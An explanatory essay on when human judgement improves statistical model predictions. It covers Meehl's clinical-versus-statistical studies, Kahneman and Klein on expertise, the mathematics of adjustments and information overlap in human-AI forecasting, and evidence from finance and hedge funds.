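# When Human Judgement Improves the Decisions of Statistical Models: Noise, Feedback and the Evidence

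## Human judgement, statistical models and the question of combining them

A statistical model predicts an outcome by applying a fixed rule to recorded facts. Banks use such models to predict whether a borrower will repay, courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and manufacturers to predict next month's sales. A loan officer, judge or planner often then considers the prediction alongside whatever else they know, and may change it or go against it. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this human review makes the result better or worse. They repeatedly discuss how noisy the outcome is and how well people can learn from results.

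Some time before 1954, a researcher named Melton asked fourteen counsellors, all graduate students in psychology or educational psychology, to forecast the first-year grades of 543 students entering an arts college. The counsellors interviewed each student for 45 minutes to an hour and had several test scores and a four-page personal questionnaire. Melton compared their forecasts with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and high-school rank, with weights taken from an earlier group of students. The formula's average error was smaller. Eleven counsellors did worse than the formula, and the other three did better by narrow margins that chance could explain.

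Melton then looked at counsellors who knew the formula's prediction before making their own. They still tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the difference was only of borderline significance. But having the formula helped the weaker counsellors, who then predicted as well as the good ones. Both findings appear in the psychologist Paul Meehl's summary of the study, which *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces.

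### What counts as an improvement

Whether Melton's formula and counsellors worked well together depends on what the combination is compared with. A college could rely on the counsellor alone, rely on the formula alone, or show the counsellor the formula's prediction and let the counsellor make the final one. *Augmentation* means that the person with the model does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the person with the model does better than either alone. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues later used the same two comparisons in a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI systems.

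Suppose a counsellor's predictions are off by 0.60 grade points on average, the formula's by 0.40, and those the counsellor makes with the formula by 0.45. Using the formula reduces the counsellor's average error by a quarter, but the college would get better predictions from the formula alone.

Many claims of success are of this kind. *Don’t Touch the Computer*, a Behavioral Scientist essay on people who overrule algorithms, describes the typical finding that people predict better with an algorithm's output than without it, but the algorithm alone is more accurate still. A study can't detect this unless it also measures the model alone. Augmentation is the right thing to measure where law or custom requires a person to decide and the only choice is whether to show them a model. Where the model could decide alone, accuracy is a reason to give a person the last word only if there is synergy.

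### Clinicians against formulas

The dispute began with comparisons between human judgement alone and a formula alone. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest example they knew of, a 1928 study by the sociologist Burgess. He took the records of 3,000 people on parole from Illinois prisons and counted how many of 21 facts about each person, such as their crime, sentence, age and earlier offences, pointed towards success or failure, giving every fact the same weight. Prison psychiatrists with access to the same facts made their own predictions. When the psychiatrists predicted success, they were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for Burgess's count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared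 with 69 percent for the count. They also declined to make a prediction in an unknown number of cases, whereas the count covered everyone.

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reviewed the published studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones. He found between 16 and 20, depending on how strictly one selected them. In all but one, the statistical predictions were about as accurate as the clinicians' or more accurate. A critic soon showed that the test statistics in the remaining study were inflated, and Grove and Meehl count that study as a tie.

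The individual studies are uneven, and a few are more informative than the total. Sarbin compared Minnesota counsellors, who had an interview, an eight-page form and extra tests to draw on, with a clerk who put two numbers into an equation. For men, the equation's predictions correlated 0.45 with actual grades and the counsellors' 0.35; for women, the figures were 0.70 and 0.69. Meehl saw no significant difference in 1954. Grove and Meehl later called the gap for men significant, but with only 73 men in the sample, the earlier reading looks safer. Either way, the extra information gave the counsellors no detectable advantage.

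Another study in the book separates observing the facts of a case from combining them into a prediction, two tasks that people usually do together. Skilled case readers rated a set of fairly complex factors from interview notes on people receiving help. A crude index built from those ratings correlated 0.52 with later progress in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same notes, they did no better than chance and did not agree with each other. Their ratings were accurate enough to be useful in a formula, but they failed to combine the information themselves. A person can therefore contribute to a prediction by supplying an input to the model, without any control over its output.

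Meehl was more careful than his reputation suggests. Nearly all the studies dealt with success in training, return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and he said that further work would have to establish in which kinds of situation each method did better. He also complained that the clinician in these studies was a shadowy figure. Only five reported results for individual clinicians, so a reader couldn't tell whether some people consistently beat the formula. He noted that a single good score proves little, because the best scorer in a group of mediocre guessers may just be the luckiest.

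He also supplied the standard argument for overriding a formula, the *broken-leg case*. A formula gives a 90 percent chance that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday. Then someone learns that he is in hospital with a broken leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so anyone who sticks to its prediction will be wrong. The example works because the fact is certain, almost settles the outcome, and is missing from the model. Meehl doubted that clinicians often have evidence that good. According to Behavioral Scientist, people who are allowed to act on such evidence tend to start "seeing broken legs everywhere".

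Forty years of further studies changed the result very little. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies in English since the 1920s, with 617 separate comparisons between human and mechanical predictions of health or human behaviour. It left out studies in which the clinician and the formula predicted different people, because one side might have had easier cases. It also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have all of the other's information and more. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

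For each study the team took the median difference in accuracy and counted a win only if it exceeded a threshold, equivalent for example to the gap between hit rates of 60 and 50 percent. In an early summary, Grove and Meehl reported 64 wins for the formula, 64 ties and 8 wins for the clinician. The totals in the full paper were 63, 65 and 8. On average the mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate. The clinicians' eight wins had no field, profession or other obvious feature in common, which disappointed the researchers because one of their aims had been to find areas where clinicians did better. The clinicians' experience and years of training made no real difference either.

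These studies are strong evidence about how people and formulas perform separately, but much weaker evidence about how a person performs with the final say over a formula, because hardly anyone in them was in that position. A clinician who predicts every case from scratch can do much worse than the formula overall and still know something about a few cases that would improve its predictions. Grove and Meehl criticised colleagues who said that they simply "use both", because a practitioner with a file of facts about one patient must still choose some way to combine those facts. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't settle whether some rule for using both would beat the formula.

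### When people become skilled

Meehl's results were hard to reconcile with another body of research, in which experienced people made fast and accurate judgements that they could barely explain. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, leading figures from the two sides, tried to work out when expert intuition can be trusted. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, and Klein had spent his studying experts at work. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes skilled intuition as a form of recognition that can develop only under two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues to what is going on or what will happen, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback.

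Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some could spot a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Interviewers took them through specific incidents and drew out a range of cues, some absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Fire commanders are the other common example. Klein found that under pressure they usually thought of one option, imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, and changed it if it wouldn't. He had expected them to compare two. Their method works because a burning building gives early signs of what will happen next, and a commander with more than ten years' experience has seen many of those signs.

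Stock traders do not meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Kahneman and Klein see a similar problem in long-range political forecasting, where the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this result to the task, arguing that large historical events are too complex for anyone to forecast many years ahead.

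They define the *validity* of an environment as how reliably the available cues indicate the outcome. An environment can be highly valid and still uncertain, as in their example of poker. A good player loses plenty of hands, but the relation between the cards, the bets and the chances of winning is stable, so a player can learn to recognise favourable bets and will do better over time by consistently making them.

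Skill is also narrower than job titles suggest. An auditor may be expert on unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. A financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well but have no idea whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. It is dangerous because people who are skilled at one task stay confident on another where they lack skill, and they can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions to trust.

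Towards the end of the article, they argue that algorithms clearly outperform people under two different conditions. The first is very low validity. Statistical analysis can find weak cues that people miss, and a formula applies them the same way every time, whereas people given the same case twice often reach different conclusions. Goldberg's finding that a statistical model of a clinician usually predicted better than the clinician supports this. The second is very high validity, where nearly perfect performance is possible and people's occasional lapses of attention become the main source of error. Their example is the automatic trains at airports.

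Kahneman and Klein also do not take the Meehl studies as proof that people are stupid. The formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians, and no study found clinicians missing a strong, simple cue that the formula used. They attribute the results to tasks that were noisy or very complex. This is plausible, but they did not grade the 136 studies by validity, so readers cannot check from their article whether the formula's lead shrinks as validity rises. They want people to keep supervising algorithms, but the supervision they describe is monitoring whether a model still works as conditions change, which someone can do well without adjusting any individual prediction.

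### Noise and feedback

Validity is similar to the *signal-to-noise ratio* in statistics, but the two are not the same. An outcome is the sum of the best prediction anyone could make from all the information available at the time and a remainder that none of that information predicts. The signal-to-noise ratio is the variance of the prediction divided by the variance of the remainder. At a ratio of 1, even the best possible forecaster explains only half the variation in the outcome and achieves a correlation of about 0.71 with it. At a ratio of 0.25, the highest achievable correlation is about 0.45.

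Those ceilings are close to the correlations that Sarbin's equation reached for women and for men. If his samples were representative, the ratio was at least about 1 for women's grades and about 0.25 for men's. Both could be higher, because a better model, or a person who knew something the equation lacked, might have predicted grades better. A model's accuracy alone cannot show how noisy its task is, because the *residual*, the outcome minus the model's prediction, mixes pure noise with whatever the model missed.

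Poker shows that validity and the ratio can differ. Luck can outweigh skill on a single hand, so the ratio for one hand's winnings is low, even though the odds are stable and a player can learn them. Over many hands the luck partly cancels, and the ratio for total winnings rises roughly in proportion to the number of hands. Anyone who calls a field noisy therefore has to specify the outcome and the period.

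*Feedback* here means information about outcomes that a person can learn from. Feedback on the task teaches what the cues mean, as when a nurse suspects an infection and the laboratory confirms it or doesn't. Feedback on the model's errors teaches when to distrust the model, and it requires a person to see the model's prediction, their own change to it and the outcome together. A doctor could have years of feedback on the task and almost none on the model's errors. The outcomes used to build the model are separate from both kinds of feedback, since they may include many thousands of results that the model's user never saw.

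Some feedback is *one-sided*, meaning that it exists for only one of the possible decisions. A judge may hear that a released defendant has reoffended, but cannot learn whether a defendant detained despite a low risk score would have done so. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

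People learn slowly even from accurate feedback when outcomes are noisy. If a planner's changes beat the model's prediction 55 percent of the time, it takes roughly 400 changes with known results to distinguish that record from chance by the usual statistical standard. Few people keep such a list, and they might not act on it if they did. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

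### Why skill may add nothing

The conditions that let people become skilled also let models become accurate, so skill alone is not enough reason to give people the last word. A commander learns from stable cues and plentiful outcomes, and a statistician needs the same things to fit a model. Kahneman and Klein's requirements for building an algorithm include a reliable, measurable outcome and a body of similar cases. A skilled person and a good model may therefore have learned largely the same thing, in which case the person's changes can add only inconsistency.

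The nurses show how a person can add to a model, and why that advantage may not last. They knew cues that were missing from the literature, so a formula based on the literature would have lacked them too. Such cues are *private information*, facts relevant to the outcome that the person has and the model does not. But once the interviewers had written the cues down, they could teach them to new nurses, and a programmer could presumably put at least some of them into a model. The nurses would then add less to the model, even though they were as skilled as before.

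One view, which follows from Kahneman and Klein, is that noise makes human changes to a model's predictions harmful, because people can't learn weak regularities from unreliable results, see patterns in chance events, and treat equal cases differently. If that is right, the damage from letting people change predictions should grow with noise and be greater in finance than in weather forecasting.

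There is also an argument for the opposite expectation. A noisy outcome takes more data to model well, so where data are scarce the model will miss things that a knowledgeable person might supply. On this view, human changes should help most in noisy tasks with short records, and least where the model has learned from many cases. Noise alone does not give people room to improve on a weak model, because nobody can predict the part of the residual that is pure noise.

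Others would say that noise matters little once we account for private information. A planner who knows that a big customer has just cancelled can improve a sales forecast even if sales are usually erratic. Without information beyond the sales history the model already has, the planner can't improve the forecast, even if sales are smooth. Two equally noisy tasks could therefore give opposite results, and to tell these views apart we need to know what information the person had that the model didn't.

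## When an adjustment to a prediction reduces error: the mathematics

Private information improves a prediction only if the person changes the prediction by a sensible amount. Suppose a model predicts that a shop will sell 100 coats, and a planner who has heard that cold weather is coming raises the forecast to 110. If the shop sells 104, the planner is right about the direction but misses by 6, while the model misses by 4. If it sells 107, the planner misses by 3 and the model by 7. The adjustment reduces the error only if the shop sells more than 105 coats, the midpoint between the two forecasts.

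### The half-the-adjustment rule

A similar halfway point decides whether a long series of adjustments does more good than harm. Call the residual r and the adjustment a. The model's error is r, and the error after the adjustment is r − a, whose square is r² − 2ar + a². Averaging over many cases and subtracting the model's own mean squared error leaves the change that the adjustments make:

E[a²] − 2E[ar]

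Here E means the average over all cases. E[a²] is the error that moving predictions adds, and it is positive whatever the person knows. 2E[ar] is the benefit, which is large when the person raises predictions that were too low and lowers those that were too high. Adjusting reduces the mean squared error only if E[ar] is more than half of E[a²]. On a graph of residuals against adjustments, this means the best-fitting line through zero must have a slope above one half. For example, a planner who always adds 10 coats reduces the error only if the residuals average more than 5 coats.

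Adjustments can improve most forecasts and still raise the mean squared error. Suppose the planner adds 10 coats to each of ten forecasts. In six cases the residual is +6, so the error shrinks from 6 to 4. In the other four it is −4, so the error grows from 4 to 14. The planner improves six of the ten forecasts, but the mean squared error rises from 28 to 88. A shop that cares only about how often the forecast is closer would still prefer the planner's forecasts.

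Adjustments that are too large can still contain useful information. If the slope is 0.2, applying the adjustments in full makes the predictions worse, but applying a fifth of each one improves them. The slope is always the best fraction to apply. A firm that keeps records of predictions, adjustments and outcomes can estimate the slope and multiply future adjustments by it.

Random variation in the adjustments adds error with no benefit to offset it. Part of an adjustment may depend on mood or on whatever the person looked at last. If the adjustment is s + e, where s is the part that the person would repeat and e is random, averages zero and has nothing to do with the case, then the change in mean squared error is E[s²] − 2E[sr] + Var(e). If the repeatable part would cut the mean squared error by 20, random variation with a standard deviation of 5 adds 25, for a net increase of 5. Averaging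 the adjustments of two equally informed people would halve the added error if their random variation were independent, for a net reduction of 7.5.

A person can also help without knowing anything about individual cases. If a model's predictions are 8 units too low on average, adding any amount between 0 and 16 to all of them reduces the mean squared error. But a programmer who noticed the same bias could add 8 to the model's output, and the person would no longer need to correct for it.

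### Overriding a yes-or-no recommendation

When a decision is yes or no, each override either corrects an error or introduces one. The benefit is the number of errors corrected minus the number introduced, so it is positive only if more than half of the overrides are right. This is the same condition as the half-the-adjustment rule.

This standard is hard to meet when the model is good. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 scans correctly and a doctor overrides it on 60. Someone choosing 60 scans at random would catch about 6 of the model's errors. The doctor catches 25, which is evidence of skill, but also reverses 35 correct classifications, so total errors rise from 100 to 110.

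The count changes if some errors are worse than others. If missing a disease is five times as bad as a false alarm, overriding a "healthy" classification is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above one in six. A doctor can therefore make good decisions even if most of these overrides turn out to be wrong. However, a fair comparison would weight the model's errors in the same way, because a model that outputs probabilities can also use one in six as its cut-off.

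### A worked example

Suppose a model's residuals average zero and have a standard deviation of 20 points, so its mean squared error is 400. A person adjusts each prediction in proportion to some information they have about the case. How much this can reduce the error depends on how strongly the information correlates with the residual, a quantity that also appears in psychologists' lens model equation. The person's accuracy at predicting the outcome without the model does not matter here, because the model may already account for all the information behind that accuracy.

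If the correlation is ρ, the best adjustments have a standard deviation of 20ρ points and reduce the squared error by a fraction ρ². Adjustments twice that size leave the squared error unchanged, and larger ones increase it. The table gives the change in squared error for adjustments of different sizes.

| Standard deviation of adjustments | Correlation with residual 0.05 | Correlation with residual 0.5 |
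|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −0.25% | −4.75% |
| 2 points | 0% | −9% |
| 5 points | +3.75% | −18.75% |
| 10 points | +20% | −25% |
| 20 points | +90% | 0% |

Two people who both make 5-point adjustments can therefore have opposite effects on the error. The one with weak information should make 1-point adjustments, and the one with strong information should adjust by more than 5. Adjusting by too much can also add far more error than the best adjustment would remove. With the weak information, 1-point adjustments reduce the squared error by at most a quarter of one percent, while 10-point adjustments raise it by 20 percent.

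### Noise and what the model missed

A person can correct only the predictable part of the residual that the model missed. An adjustment can't correlate with the pure noise except by luck, so the noise drops out of E[ar]. The noise raises the expected squared error by the same amount with or without the adjustment, so it doesn't affect the difference between the two.

People can therefore have much more room to improve predictions in one field than in another, even when the models are equally weak. Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 points in both fields. In the first, they are all noise, so the best adjustment is zero. In the second, noise has a standard deviation of only 10 points, and facts known to local managers account for the rest of the variation. A manager who used those facts perfectly would cut the typical error from 20 points to 10.

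The part that the model missed may be predictable from its own data, perhaps because a programmer fitted a straight line to a curved relationship. A better model could then replace the person's contribution. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) describes a statistical test for information that no model using those data could supply. The test checks whether the person's forecasts are still related to the outcomes after accounting for all the recorded data. For example, if a doctor predicts worse outcomes for some patients than for others with identical records, and those patients do fare worse more often than chance would explain, the doctor must be using information outside the records. A doctor can pass the test even if a model is much more accurate overall.

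Passing the test is necessary for the person to add private information, but it does not guarantee a better result, because the person may still adjust by the wrong amount. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions, rather than forecasts, are related to students' later results in ways that administrative data cannot explain. Such a relationship could mean that the advisers saw which students needed help, or that the help changed the results. The test is therefore harder to interpret when people act on cases as well as predict them.

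### How many results it takes to learn

Although noise does not appear in the error formula, it makes the right size of adjustment harder to learn. Suppose the part of the residual that a planner's information can predict has a standard deviation of 10 points. Used perfectly, the information reduces the mean squared error by 100, however much noise there is. But its correlation with the residual falls from 0.5 when the noise has a standard deviation of about 17 points to 0.05 when the noise has a standard deviation of about 200.

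A two-sided test at the 5 percent level needs about 29 cases to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting one of 0.05. A planner who makes twenty forecasts a month could collect 29 results in the second month but would need about 13 years to collect 3,100. The wait would be longer if one event, such as a recession, affected many of the forecasts at once.

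Even 3,100 cases would show only that the information is related to the residuals. To show that the adjustments reduce error, we have to distinguish the slope from one half rather than from zero. That takes about four times as many cases, roughly 12,500, even if the person's adjustments are already the ideal size. Few people will have that many results from one stable task, but a model's developers will often have more.

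However, a person doesn't always need past results to know how much a fact matters. A planner who reads that a customer has cancelled an order for 500 coats can subtract 500 straight away. The broken leg in Meehl's example works the same way. The sample-size problem is most serious for vague impressions, such as a feeling that the market is weakening, because only a record of results can show whether to adjust by 1 point or 10.

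### Counting shared evidence twice

The worked example treats the person's information as separate from the model's. In practice the two often overlap, as when a doctor and a model use the same blood test. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who does not account for the overlap.

In their example, one person in a thousand has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one flags a patient, the chance of disease is about 6.5 percent. If both do so using independent evidence, the chance is 83 percent, which could justify treatment that neither would have recommended alone. But if both relied on the same test result and always agreed, the second flag would add no information. A doctor who treated it as independent would then estimate the chance of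 disease at 83 percent when it was still about 6.5 percent.

Their theory represents all the evidence about an outcome as a large collection of equally informative clues with independent, normally distributed errors. The person and the AI system each average some of the clues, and their selections can overlap. *Information overlap*, written λ, is the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. The person knows the precision of each average (one divided by the variance of its errors) but combines the two as though they had no clues in common, and so counts any shared clue twice. If the AI system already uses every clue the person has, the person still adjusts its prediction, even though the right adjustment is zero.

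Amin and colleagues show that the benefit of giving a person the AI system's prediction equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for misusing it. For a person who double counts evidence, the mean squared error is 1/T + 2λτ/T², where τ is the precision of the AI system's evidence and T is the total precision of that evidence, the person's evidence and prior knowledge. The second term is the error added by overlap, and it is zero when λ is zero.

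The table applies their formulas to a case where the person's evidence is exactly as precise as what was known beforehand. Its figures compare the precision of the AI system's evidence with the precision of the person's.

| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with the AI system is best | AI system alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | Never | Up to 2.6 times as precise | Above 2.6 times |
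| Two thirds | Below 0.67 times as precise | 0.67 to 1.1 times | Above 1.1 times |
| Four fifths | Below equal precision | Never | Above equal precision |

When the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI system helps, because most of its evidence is new to the person. Above one half, a weak system makes the person less accurate, and synergy is possible only within a limited range of precision. In this case, synergy disappears once the overlap exceeds three quarters. Someone who recognised the overlap and weighted the evidence correctly would never do worse than they or the AI system would alone.

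Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI systems keep improving and people keep misusing them in the same way, AI alone must eventually be best. In their theory, however, the sources an AI system can access limit its precision, so AI alone may never be best if the person has enough evidence from elsewhere. They leave measuring the overlap in real occupations to future work, so the thresholds cannot yet be applied to any particular field. Their theory also assumes that the person never learns, but feedback on the combined prediction could teach someone to give less weight to agreement between sources that share evidence.

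### Relying on a source of unknown quality

In that theory, the person knows how accurate the AI system is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a decision-maker who does not. This person can easily compare many AI predictions with their own but observes few outcomes, so the relationship between the AI predictions and the truth is uncertain. For instance, a scientist could ask a language model to predict the results of a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but could run only a few of them.

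When the decision-maker knows how all the quantities are related, any AI information that is not redundant can reduce the squared error. The formula for the change is the one derived above, except that the AI prediction now adjusts the person's. Byun and Wilder set a stricter test for when the decision-maker is uncertain about these relationships. The same way of using the AI prediction must reduce error for every relationship the decision-maker considers possible.

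Two conditions are enough to guarantee an improvement. The AI prediction must have at least some minimum positive relationship with the outcome, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's. If the errors may be positively correlated, a guarantee exists only when

γ < δ × (share of the outcome's variation that the person leaves unexplained)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the two sources' errors, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI prediction and the outcome. A person who explains 20 percent of the variation can tolerate four times as much shared error as one who explains 80 percent. A better forecaster therefore needs to be more certain that the AI system makes different mistakes. The exact threshold assumes normally distributed errors. Byun and Wilder extend the result about negatively related errors to a wider class of cases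 and find similar conditions for yes-or-no investment decisions.

The same algebra applies whether the starting prediction comes from a person or a model. Suppose a firm has a well-tested model and a new analyst who wants to adjust its predictions. The inequality shows when the firm can be sure, before seeing many results, that the analyst's adjustments will help. It also shows why feedback is valuable. As outcomes accumulate, the firm no longer needs a guarantee that covers the worst case, and can safely use weaker information.

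Byun and Wilder then compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and a smaller version of it. For 181 questions, they used human forecasts from ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events. The errors in these forecasts and in GPT-5's had a correlation of 0.963. Optimally rescaled, the human forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.154, and adding GPT-5's forecasts left it at 0.154. For 43 social science survey experiments, the errors of people and the smaller model had a correlation of only 0.216, and adding the model's forecasts reduced the squared error by about 3 percent.

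Telling the smaller model to take a contrarian view of the survey experiments increased its squared error by about 23 percent. But it also changed the error correlation from 0.216 to −0.338, which made the model slightly more useful in combination with the human predictions. The combined predictions had a squared error about 6 percent lower than the rescaled human predictions alone. This was the only one of 12 pairings of instruction and task in which the correlation became negative, so the result is weak support for any particular instruction.

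The ForecastBench result should be read with caution. Before rescaling, the mean squared error was 0.514 for the people and 0.451 for GPT-5, although answering 50 percent every time would give at most 0.25 on outcomes between 0 and 1. The cause of these large errors may also have made the two sets of errors look alike.

Noise in the outcome also makes forecasters' errors correlate, because they all miss the same noise. Suppose two forecasters' own errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the outcome contains noise with a standard deviation of 20. Their total errors would correlate at 0.94, yet averaging the two forecasts would still cut the mean squared error from 425 to 412.5. A high correlation between errors may thus reflect noise, shared evidence or both. The relationship between a person's adjustments and the model's residuals is a more direct guide to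 whether those adjustments help.

### When the model keeps improving

A person may also leave most predictions alone and change only those that look unreasonable. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, call this a guardrail. In their example, software recommends a petrol price of $5.10 a gallon. The station manager knows that a rival around the corner charges $4.80, decides that $5.00 is the most the station can charge, and lowers the price to that limit. The manager accepts any recommendation below $5.00.

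A limit that is always above the best price can only help. A lower limit affects more recommendations but is also more likely to block a good one. The manager has to set the limit before anyone knows the best price.

Chen and colleagues show how accurate a person's limit on a prediction needs to be as the model gets more data. Suppose a model predicts an average from n past results with a standard deviation of σ, and the person sets an upper limit that doesn't depend on those results. The limit is sure to help if, when it is too low, its mean squared shortfall from the true average is no more than σ²/2n. With a standard deviation of 20 points and 10 past results, that allows a typical shortfall of about 4.5 points. With 1,000 results, it allows less than half a point. The model's error shrinks as data accumulate, so to keep helping, the limit must either almost never be too low or become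 more accurate at least as quickly.

They identify three situations in which the person can still help however much data the model has:

- The software may lack information about competitors. If two petrol stations' past prices rose and fell together, software that sees only one station's prices will underestimate how many customers a higher price would drive away. It will then recommend a price that is too high. Matching a cheaper rival improves revenue unless the rival's price is far below the competitive level.

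- The model may assume the wrong relationship. Software that fits a straight line to a curved relationship between price and demand will settle on the wrong price even with unlimited data. A manager can see which tested price earned the most and restrict the software to the range between the neighbouring tested prices. With enough sales at each price, this range will contain the best price, provided that profit rises to a single peak and then falls.

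- The records may be wrong. If 10 percent of past sales figures are 50 units too high, the model's predictions will be 5 units too high on average. More records with the same fault won't help. In that case an upper limit does no harm even if it is up to 5 units below the highest correct prediction.

In all three situations, part of the residual remains predictable even with more data of the same kind. But some of these faults can be repaired. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods could fit a curved demand relationship better and that statisticians have ways of handling faulty records. Their results show that a person can improve on software with an uncorrected fault, which is a lower standard than improving on the best available model.

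Their negative result also depends on assuming that people do not learn from the growing data. They argue that people generally can't find complex patterns in large datasets. That is reasonable for a manager relying on a rule of thumb, but less so for someone who gets quick, accurate feedback on every prediction. Such a person might keep improving the limit, but would need to do so about as fast as the model improves.

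## Investors, analysts and lenders who adjust financial models

Investors get slow and unreliable feedback. Unforeseeable events move share prices so much that good and bad forecasters can have similar records for decades. Lenders also predict financial outcomes, but they may have private information about a borrower. Comparing investors with lenders helps to separate the effect of noise from the effect of private information.

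### Why returns are hard to predict

As Kahneman and Klein noted, competition among traders removes most of what anyone could predict, because buyers who see that a share is about to rise push up its price until there is little left to gain. Israel, Kelly and Moskowitz (2020), in *Can Machines "Learn" Finance?*, argue that prices then move mostly on unexpected news. All three work for AQR, an investment firm that relies heavily on statistical models. They accept that a little predictability survives, because trading costs money, the law bars certain trades, and investors want extra return for holding risky assets. By their estimate, an average share has an expected return of about 5 percent a year above cash, with a standard deviation of nearly 40 percent.

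Researchers often measure predictability by R², the share of the variation in returns that a forecast explains. Israel and colleagues predicted US stock market returns between 1926 and 2018 using only the ratio of share prices to companies' average earnings over the previous ten years.

| Length of period predicted | R² | Number of separate periods |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.5% | 1,115 |
| One year | 7.7% | 93 |
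| Three years | 28.3% | 31 |
| Five years | 29.6% | 19 |

Forecasts over longer periods explain more of the variation in returns, but there are fewer periods to learn from. Five-year returns look fairly predictable, yet 93 years of history contain only 19 separate cases. The percentages also overstate how well the formula predicts, because Israel and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same years.

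Large machine-learning models can explain slightly more of the monthly return, even in later data not used to fit them. The finance newsletter arpitrage, in *6. Signal and Noise*, gives an R² of around 1.8 percent on the S&P 500 index of large US companies for the neural networks in a well-known comparison by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. For individual shares, the R² is only about 0.4 percent. Israel and colleagues call the resulting gains for investors significant but "by no means revolutionary", and warn that the extra predictability may be concentrated in shares that are expensive to trade.

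An R² of 1.8 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. Under the test used in the previous section, an investor who makes one forecast a month would need about 36 years of results to have a good chance of detecting that correlation. At an R² of 0.5 percent, the investor would need about 130 years. Someone who adjusts a model's forecasts would probably need even longer, because the adjustments have to predict what the model missed.

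A manager's overall record takes just as long to interpret. Suppose a manager beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly lead has a standard deviation of 10 points. An investor would need almost 200 years of results to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that record from luck.

Predicting many shares at once provides less evidence of an analyst's skill than the number of predictions suggests, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Israel and colleagues found an average correlation of 71 percent between pairs of 100 widely studied portfolios of US shares. If 50 bets were that closely correlated, their average result would be about as informative as that of 1.4 independent bets. Individual shares move together less than portfolios do, and an analyst can remove some of the shared movement by judging each share against the market. Even so, 50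 correct calls in one good month are much weaker evidence of skill than 50 independent correct calls would be.

The relationships also change. Once enough traders act on a pattern, it fades, so a lesson that took ten years to learn may be out of date. Israel and colleagues point out that image recognition doesn't have this problem, because cats don't change when software learns to recognise them.

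These difficulties limit models as well as people. The image-recognition network AlexNet has about 61 million adjustable parameters, while investors have a few hundred thousand monthly returns on individual shares to learn from, and only a few hundred on any one currency or government bond. They can't run experiments to produce more. A knowledgeable person might therefore add useful information that a model couldn't learn from the data.

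Israel and colleagues want people to build economic knowledge into a model when they design it. Most economic theories hold that a few shared sources of risk, called factors, drive the returns on nearly all assets. If the model starts with this structure, it doesn't have to be estimated from scarce data. The team reports a comparison of portfolios by Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation. The ratio was 0.18 with five factors that researchers had defined by hand. Two machine-learning models that kept the general structure but estimated the factors from data achieved 1.05 and 1.45. Human knowledge was useful for choosing the general structure, but software was better at estimating the factors within it.

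Some financial outcomes are less noisy than this. The size of future price swings is much easier to predict than their direction, and large investors can estimate the cost of their next trade from millions of past ones. A person's chance of learning to improve on a model could therefore differ greatly between two desks at the same firm.

### Systematic and discretionary funds

Fund returns seem to offer a way to test whether people do better than rules. Systematic hedge funds trade by rules, with little or no daily human intervention, while managers of discretionary funds decide on trades themselves. *Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared the two kinds of fund from 1996 to 2014.

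LeCompte's *The Value of Fund Manager Discretion?* compares systematic and discretionary funds in a sample of 9,137, using alpha, the return left after subtracting what a fund's exposure to common risks would have earned. Without this adjustment, a fund could look skilful just because it held riskier assets during a good period. Among macro funds, which bet on things such as currencies and interest rates, systematic funds had an average alpha of 4.9 percent a year after costs and discretionary funds 1.6 percent. Among funds that trade shares, systematic funds averaged 1.1 percent and discretionary funds 1.2 percent.

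Harvey and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of manager perform similarly after adjusting for risk, and that investors have no good reason to avoid systematic funds. This fairly describes the share funds, but the gap of 3.3 points a year among macro funds is large. Harvey has advised the hedge fund company Man Group since 2005, so he is not a neutral observer.

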